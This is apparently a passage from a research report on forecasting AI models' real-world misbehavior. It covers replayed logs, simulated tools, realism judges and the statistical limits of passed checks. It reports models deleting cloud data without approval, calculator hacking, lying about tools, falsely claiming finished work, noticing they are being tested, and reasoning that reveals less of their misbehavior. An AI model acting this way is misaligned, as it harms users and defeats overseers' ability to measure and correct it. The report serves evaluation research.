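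Tuning against a discriminator risks Goodharting, although improving the discriminator too makes it harder to succeed by exploiting one fixed weakness. The 49.5% figure still covers only one model with one prompt. In later tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the discriminator, chose the simulated turn 42% of the time when the replies were its own. These figures are much higher than those for the Petri audits, but a Petri auditor has to invent the entire conversation.

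The researchers also checked whether the simulated tools changed the model's behavior. They had GPT-5.4 redo its own sessions with simulated tools and compared its misbehavior rates with those in the original sessions. The rates were similar in each category, with differences roughly within the margin of error. This is better evidence than the win rate, because nobody had tuned the simulator to reproduce those rates. The check would probably have revealed a problem like the one with calculator hacking, at least for behaviors common enough to count. But it tests the old model, which tends to repeat commands whose results are on record. A new model that runs different commands relies more on results the simulator invents.

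The replays predicted more serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without approval, from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 coding tasks. A grader flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's replies, 53% fewer than the 73 it flagged for GPT-5.6 Sol. A discriminator chose Astra's simulated turn over the real one 42.6% of the time, so the replays looked about as realistic as before. But Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original sessions.

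The original sessions came from several models, so the 0.76% doesn't show how often Astra would have suspected a test in real use. OpenAI considers the 42.6% more informative for this reason. When it counted only tasks in which neither model showed signs of suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This filter excludes only suspicion that appears in the reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning discloses less about its misbehavior than Sol's does. As with the Petri audits, an environment that convinced an older model may not convince a newer one.

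### Old public chats in place of private logs

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs. To see how much this matters, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from these chats were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. Although the WildChat conversations were two or three years old, in 63.9% of comparisons between two models the forecasts were still right about which would misbehave more, where guessing would give 50%.

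*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) looks more closely at where the public chats fall short. About two-thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. In six categories related to agents and tools, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. The errors are raw ratios, which become very large when one of the rates is close to zero, so a few rare behaviors may account for much of the gap. Calculator hacking is one of the six, yet GPT-5.1 did it about as often in the public chats as in real use.

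Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either, and some kinds of dishonesty are hard to recognize without it. In this analysis, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behavior from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. Accuracy fell most for concealed uncertainty, where the final answer may not show that the model was uncertain.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank models from four companies by how often a judge found something wrong with their replies. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, this ranking agreed with Petri's on 53 of 55 pairs, even though Petri's scenarios are all invented. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary failures, such as false claims and excessive compliance, may drive both rankings. If so, the agreement is only limited support for synthetic audits, because it shows little about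 the rare, serious behavior that Petri is meant to provoke.

The coding-assistant company would gain little from WildChat, which contains hardly anything like a 200-turn project. SWE-chat would be a closer match, but nobody has compared forecasts based on it with a developer's real misbehavior rates.

### Failures too rare to appear

A sample of real conversations contains rare situations only about as often as they arise. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance of at least one case in a million replays is

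1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 1 − *e*<sup>−0.1</sup> ≈ 9.5%

Nine times out of ten, the developer would see nothing. OpenAI says the limit of its method in these experiments was about one case in 200,000 messages, and it still uses adversarial tests for anything rarer.

Finding no cases does put an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no cases in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a developer who finds nothing can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. For 100,000 replays, the limit is 0.003%. For the company's 400 projects, it is 0.75%, which still allows up to 7,500 unapproved deletions in a million projects. To show that a failure occurs less than once in 10 million conversations, the company would need about 30 million replays with no cases.

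Discovering a new kind of misbehavior takes more than one example, because someone has to notice the pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would find any new type that appeared at least ten times. In a sample of 700,000 conversations, that let them rule out new types with a rate above about 0.003%. A type at that rate would appear about 20 times on average, which leaves room for it to appear less often by chance. The calculation still depends on the search never missing a type with ten examples.

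If the grader misses half of all failures, finding none supports an upper limit on the failure rate of only about 6/*n*. If it wrongly flags one good reply in 100,000, a failure that occurs once in a million replies will be outnumbered ten to one by false alarms. Comparing forecasts with real use doesn't reveal these errors, because the same grader labels both.

A developer can find more failures with the same number of replays by choosing more of the conversations where failures seem likely, then correcting for that choice. Suppose that unapproved deletions happen only when a user asks the assistant to tidy up, and that 1% of conversations include such a request. A million replays of those conversations would contain about as many deletions as 100 million chosen at random. The developer would multiply the rate it found by 0.01 to get the overall rate. Williams and colleagues propose this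 for future work. But the developer has to know which conversations are risky, and a tester who had never thought of Tibet would not know to choose conversations that mention it.

### A history written by the old model

Real logs would give the company 200-turn histories that are hard to match with generated ones, but the old model wrote the replies in them. After release, the new model would reach turn 201 having written the earlier replies itself. As the work on inserted answers showed, models can sometimes detect that they didn't write a conversation, and their predictions are less certain after another model's text.

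The error decomposition suggests that the source of the conversations usually matters less than the environment, but it averages over conversations of all lengths. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is very long, and replay gets the misbehavior rate in those conversations wrong by a factor of ten. If the model actually misbehaves at the same rate in long conversations as in the rest, the overall rate would be off by only about 1%. Williams and colleagues also found in early experiments that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. Either result could be different in a comparison limited to very long conversations.

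Replaying one reply also hides mistakes that build up. Suppose the coding assistant summarizes its notes every 20 turns, and the old model always keeps the rule about asking before it deletes a file. The new model drops the rule from 1% of its summaries. After ten summaries, it will have lost the rule in nearly 10% of projects. A replay at turn 201 would show none of these failures, because it would give the new model the old model's notes, which still include the rule.

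Another difficulty is that few of the company's logs contain the rule. The company could insert it at turn 1 of a real project and leave the rest unchanged. But if the old assistant deleted a file at turn 90 without asking, and the user didn't object because there was no rule, the edited history would show a broken rule and a user who didn't mind. The new model might reasonably conclude that the rule no longer applied. Fixing this would mean rewriting turn 90 and everything that followed from it, which would again make the result partly synthetic.

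## How much a passed check establishes

Even developers with real logs may have to rewrite parts of them, as the deletion rule shows, so they will often need to rely on realism checks. How much a pass should reassure them depends mainly on how closely the model's behavior follows the features the check measures.

### What matching features guarantees

As before, let *b*(*h*) be the probability that the new coding model deletes files without asking when its history is *h*. It can always be written as a weighted sum of the checked features plus a remainder:

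*b*(*h*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*f*₁(*h*) + … + *w*ₖ*f*ₖ(*h*) + *r*(*h*)

Each weight *w*ᵢ is the change in risk when feature *f*ᵢ rises by one unit. The remainder *r*(*h*) is whatever the weighted sum gets wrong for that history, perhaps because features interact or because the model responds to something nobody measured. Let *m*ᵢ be the difference between the real and synthetic averages of feature *i*, and let *R* be the largest size of *r* for any history. The real and synthetic deletion rates then differ by at most

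|*w*₁| |*m*₁| + … + |*w*ₖ| |*m*ₖ| + 2*R*

*R* counts twice because the remainder could average +*R* over the real histories and −*R* over the synthetic ones.

Suppose the company measures failed commands and curtness on scales from 0 to 1, with weights of 0.10 and 0.05. If the averages differ by 0.02 and 0.10, the mismatches add at most 0.7 percentage points. If the remainder can be as large as 5 points, the total bound is 10.7 points. Matching both features perfectly would only lower the bound to 10 points. Checking more features might shrink the remainder, but the company doesn't know the remainder's size or the weights.

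The gap can be as large as the bound allows. Suppose the check covers only the share of commands that fail in each project, and the risk of an unapproved deletion is the square of that share. In every synthetic project, half the commands fail. In half of the real projects every command fails, and in the other half none do. The average share is 50% in both sets, but the deletion rate is 25% in the synthetic set and 50% in the real one. The straight line that best fits the square is off by at most 12.5 points, and the bound is twice that, which equals the 25-point gap.

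*Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) states the general rule, and *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (2014) gives a short proof. Suppose two distributions on an interval have the same average, the same average square and so on up to some power. The largest possible difference between their averages of a continuous function is then twice the error of the function's best approximation by a polynomial of that degree. In the three-feature example, matching each individual feature and each pair leaves a remainder of up to 12.5 points, so the rates could differ by up to twice that, or 25 points.

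Statisticians use similar bounds when they compare treated and untreated patients. *The Balancing Act in Causal Inference* (Ben-Michael, Feller and colleagues, 2021) explains that comparing average characteristics is natural when the outcome is roughly a weighted sum of them. Any two groups differ somehow, so researchers have to agree on which differences matter. *Outcome Assumptions and Duality Theory for Balancing Weights* (Bruns-Smith and Feller, 2022) considers researchers who give some patients more weight to make one group resemble another. Unless the weights reproduce the other group's whole distribution of characteristics, the researchers can't bound the error without assuming something about how the outcome depends on those characteristics.

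### What a judge can prove

Total variation distance limits the difference for every behavior at once. For labels, it was half the sum of the differences in share. For whole histories, it is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any set of histories *A*:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = max<sub>*A*</sub> |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|

A distance of 0.03 would mean that the real and synthetic rates of any behavior differ by at most 3 percentage points, whatever the model responds to. But *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) points out that nobody can estimate this distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions.

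A judge can still show that the distance is at least a certain size. Suppose a judge labels single transcripts as real or synthetic with balanced accuracy *a*, and let *A* be the set it labels real. Then

*a* = ½[*P*(*A*) + 1 − *Q*(*A*)], so *P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*) = 2*a* − 1

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set. If a judge can tell their samples apart with a balanced accuracy of *a*, the distance must be at least 2*a* − 1. For a balanced accuracy of 80%, that is at least 0.6.

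A judge's balanced accuracy of 50% shows only that the distance between the two sets of transcripts is at least zero, which is true of any distance. A better judge might separate the same transcripts perfectly. The detector's failure to recognize OpenAI's replays therefore sets no upper limit on how far they were from real use.

A realism win rate proves less than the same accuracy on single transcripts, because a judge that sees a pair has two chances to notice something. In the coding audits, a win rate of 32.8% meant the judge was right 67.2% of the time. That accuracy would prove a distance of at least 0.34 on single transcripts, but on pairs it proves only that the distance is at least about 0.19.

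A large distance doesn't prove that a test is bad, either. If every synthetic history ended with an extra blank line and no real one did, the distance would be 1, but the model might behave exactly the same.

### Generators that pass every judge of a given size

Even trying every judge up to some size can miss a lack of variety. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* for adversarial training, where the judges are discriminators that score how real each example looks.

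Suppose a generator only repeats *m* examples drawn from the real distribution, and each discriminator has *p* parameters. If *m* is at least about *p*/*ε*², ignoring constants and logarithms, then with probability at least 1 − *e*<sup>−*p*</sup>, every such discriminator's average score on the repeated examples is within *ε* of its average on the full real distribution. This theorem assumes that scores are bounded and don't change too abruptly with the parameters. Giving a discriminator more real examples doesn't help, because its size limits it.

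The proof works because there are a limited number of meaningfully different discriminators of a given size, and a large enough sample is representative for all of them at once. A small sample is enough for a few fixed judges. Suppose the company uses ten judges that score histories from 0 to 1, and the generator repeats 300 real histories chosen at random. There is at least a 95% chance that all ten average scores will be within 0.1 of their true values. But the 300 histories would probably not include a situation that occurs in one real project in 1,000.

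For a discriminator with a billion parameters and an *ε* of 0.1, the theorem requires roughly 100 billion examples, so it doesn't show that a large language model would accept a generator with only 300 histories. It also covers only discriminators that score one example at a time. Checking for duplicates would expose this generator, since 400 histories drawn from a pool of 300 would contain about 266 matching pairs. A generator that paraphrased its 300 histories would be harder to detect.

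Later work has both strengthened and softened this result:

- Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs*, show that even discriminators with a single neuron can, as a set, tell any two distributions apart in principle. But the set also has to be small enough for its verdicts on a finite sample to hold for new data.
- *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) argues that discriminators designed for a specific kind of generator can reduce the missing variety. A tester who knows how a generator works may therefore be able to build a better check for it.
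- Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, show that unlimited data wouldn't solve the problem. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, some simple generators are far from the real distribution, yet no discriminator of practical size can detect it.
- Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give a more encouraging result. If a large enough recurrent network learns to predict the next token well enough, no judge below a chosen size can reliably tell its continuations of real documents from the originals within a window of *k* tokens. The network has to be larger for larger judges and longer windows.

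The generators that Chen and colleagues describe work like the pseudorandom number generators used in encryption. A program that stretches 100 random bits into 200 can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings. The output's total variation distance from true randomness is almost 1, yet if the program is good, the output passes every practical test. Nobody is likely to build such a program into a history generator by accident, so the result shows only that a passed check can't rule out a large difference between the distributions.

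Cao and Vempala's result suggests that training a generator on real logs may work better than prompting a model to invent histories. But the company's 400 logs are probably too few for this, and a 200-turn history is a very long continuation.

The size of the discriminators matters because the model under test also reacts to differences between histories. If one of the discriminators could compute the probability that this model deletes a file, a match on all their scores would also mean nearly equal deletion rates. A model that is larger than the discriminators, or different from them, may respond to something that none of them can detect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that the theorem "does not certify that the chosen game captures all aspects of the data distribution."

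### The unknown term in the domain-adaptation bound

Researchers in domain adaptation study when a classifier that works on one kind of data will work on another, such as a spam filter that moves to a new user's email. In the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, take the synthetic histories as the first kind of data and the real ones as the second. An error is a wrong choice between deleting a file and asking first. With high probability,

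real error ≤ synthetic error + ½*d* + sampling allowance + *λ*

Any two classifiers from a chosen class disagree with each other at some rate on synthetic histories and at some rate on real ones. *d* is twice the largest difference between those two rates for any pair in the class. A tester can estimate *d* without knowing the correct choice for any history.

The last term, *λ*, is the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve on real and synthetic data. Measuring *λ* requires the correct choices for real histories, which a realism check doesn't use.

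Suppose every history in both sets ends with "clean this up." All the synthetic users want files deleted, but 20% of the real users only want their code reformatted. If the texts are otherwise identical, *d* is zero, and a model that always deletes makes no errors in the test. In real use, the model is wrong 20% of the time, and *λ* is also 20%. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also notes that reducing the divergence may not be enough if no classifier does well on both sets.

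*On $f$-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows how to replace *λ* with a term based on how badly the correct rule for one kind of data performs on the other. Calculating this term still requires correct answers for real data.

The sampling allowance is also too large. With 400 histories of each kind and a very simple class of classifiers (its VC dimension, which measures flexibility, is 10), the allowance is about 2.3 at 95% confidence. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless at that sample size. Reducing the allowance to 0.1 would take roughly 450,000 histories of each kind. The bound shows which quantities matter, but the company can't use it to certify a test.

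### What a pass does to the odds

Bayes' rule gives the company a usable number if it is willing to make three estimates. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that its synthetic histories have a mismatch that would change the new model's behavior. The check catches 60% of such mismatches and gives a false alarm on 10% of sound batches. Out of 1,000 batches, 300 would have a mismatch, and 120 of those would pass. Of the 700 sound batches, 630 would pass. The chance of a mismatch after a pass is therefore

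120 / (120 + 630) = 16%

A pass cuts the risk roughly in half, while a failure would raise it from 30% to 72%. The result of a pass depends heavily on the detection rate and on how the company uses the check:

| Situation | Mismatched batches that pass | Sound batches that pass | Chance of a mismatch after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check described above | 40% | 90% | 16% |
| The check detects only 20% of mismatches | 80% | 90% | 28% |
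| The batch also passes a second, independent check with the same error rates | 16% | 81% | 8% |
| The company generates new batches until one passes, up to five times | 92% | Nearly 100% | 28% |

The last row assumes that the generator repeats the same mismatch in every batch and that the check has an independent 60% chance of catching it each time. If so, a pass after repeated attempts is almost no evidence that the batch is free of the mismatch.

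The 60% would probably come from planted faults. The check may detect fewer of the mismatches that arise on their own, because testers may not have thought of them and they may affect only part of a batch. In one of the filtering tests by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, a measure separated normal groups from groups with favoritism almost perfectly (0.99) when every relevant replay had the fault, but barely better than guessing (0.55) when only one replay in ten had it.

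A detection rate can also fall after developers fix what the check finds. Suppose a check always catches six kinds of mismatch and never catches four others. If all ten are equally common, its detection rate is 60%. Once the developers remove every mismatch it caught, only the other four kinds remain, so its detection rate drops to zero and running it again would add no assurance.

### The case for feature checks

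Feature checks are still worth running. The company could count failed commands and measure message lengths across 800 histories in seconds, without paying for a judge. A simple count can expose gross errors, such as simulated customers who almost never write very short messages. It also shows the developers what to fix, which a judge's verdict may not do.

Feature checks can also fully support claims about results that depend only on the checked features. Suppose the company wants to predict what it will pay for the new model to read its histories at a fixed price per token. The cost of each history is its number of tokens times that price, so a match on the average number of tokens guarantees a match on the average cost, even if the histories are unrealistic in every other way.

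Riasat proves a similar guarantee for the slope of one feature against another. When the variances match, the error in the slope equals the covariance error divided by the product of √2 and the variance of the feature used for prediction, so the slope is exact if the covariance error is zero.

Broader guarantees need stronger assumptions. *On generalization in moment-based domain adaptation* (2020) considers smooth distributions with high entropy, which have no sharp spikes. If two such distributions match well on a finite list of moments (averages of powers and products of features), there is a limit to how much they can differ overall. Synthetic conversations are unlikely to meet this condition if, for example, they all contain the same hidden tag.

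If the features don't match, the company can reweight its synthetic projects instead of generating new ones. For example, if too few projects have many failed commands, it can count those projects more heavily. Bruns-Smith and Feller used data from a program of home visits and childcare for infants with low birth weight, and reweighted 608 children who weren't in the program to resemble 139 who were. The best weights reduced the largest possible bias by only about 13%, and reweighting made the estimate's variance up to 1.7 times as large. Reweighting also can't supply kinds of projects missing from the batch.

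### Features that the developers haven't seen

When developers choose weights or tune a generator to make certain features match, a match on those features is no longer independent evidence. To get independent evidence, someone else could choose other features and keep them secret until the generator is finished. If the secret features match as well as the ones the developers knew about, the developers probably haven't just tuned the generator to the check.

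If 20 features chosen at random from a large pool all match, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of the features in the pool are mismatched. This assumes that the comparison reliably catches a mismatch in each feature. The pool contains only features that someone thought of, and it should include combinations of features as well as single ones. Once the developers see the results and revise the generator, the tested features are no longer secret, so each new version needs to be checked on a new set of features.

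### Faults chosen to change behavior

Planted faults measure how often the check notices a known problem, which hidden features can't measure. The company needs this detection rate for the Bayesian calculation. Another team could plant faults in only some of the histories, run the new model on them, and keep the faults that change its behavior, so that harmless changes of style don't count toward the rate. The team should also run the check on untouched real histories to measure false alarms.

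Even then, the resulting rate applies only to faults like the planted ones.

### Comparing the model's own behavior

The company could also run the new model on both real and synthetic histories and compare how often it deletes files. This measures the difference in rates directly and captures the effect of whatever the model responds to, so the company doesn't need a list of features. If the rates clearly differ, the company can't use the synthetic rate to estimate the real one, no matter how realistic the synthetic histories look.

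How much a pass establishes then depends on the size of the difference the company needs to rule out. Suppose the new model deletes files without asking after 10% of the real histories, and the company runs 400 real and 400 synthetic histories with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the synthetic rate were 20%, the company would have about a 98% chance of noticing the difference, and a pass would lower the 30% risk of a mismatch that large to about 1%. If the synthetic rate were 13%, it would have only a 26% chance of noticing, and a pass would lower the risk of a mismatch that small only to about 25%.

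Equal overall rates can also hide errors that cancel, such as too many deletions in long projects and too few in short ones. Comparing the rates within each group would reveal this, but those rates would have wider margins of error.

A developer can also compare a test's conclusions instead of its rates, as Zhou, Hsu and colleagues did with their rankings of nine agents. The ranking from real users alone required about 1,000 sessions per agent.

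The comparison also needs real histories that contain the situation of interest, and the company has few that include the deletion rule. It could compare a more common behavior instead, such as how often the model runs tests before saying its work is finished. But a match on one behavior doesn't guarantee a match on another, because the two may depend on different features. The real histories have to run in the same software the model will use after release, since software differences caused the largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts.

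Rare behavior is the hardest to compare. If a model deletes files in one of every 1,000 real histories and two of every 1,000 synthetic ones, the company would need about 23,500 histories of each kind for an 80% chance of noticing the difference, but it has only 400 real ones.
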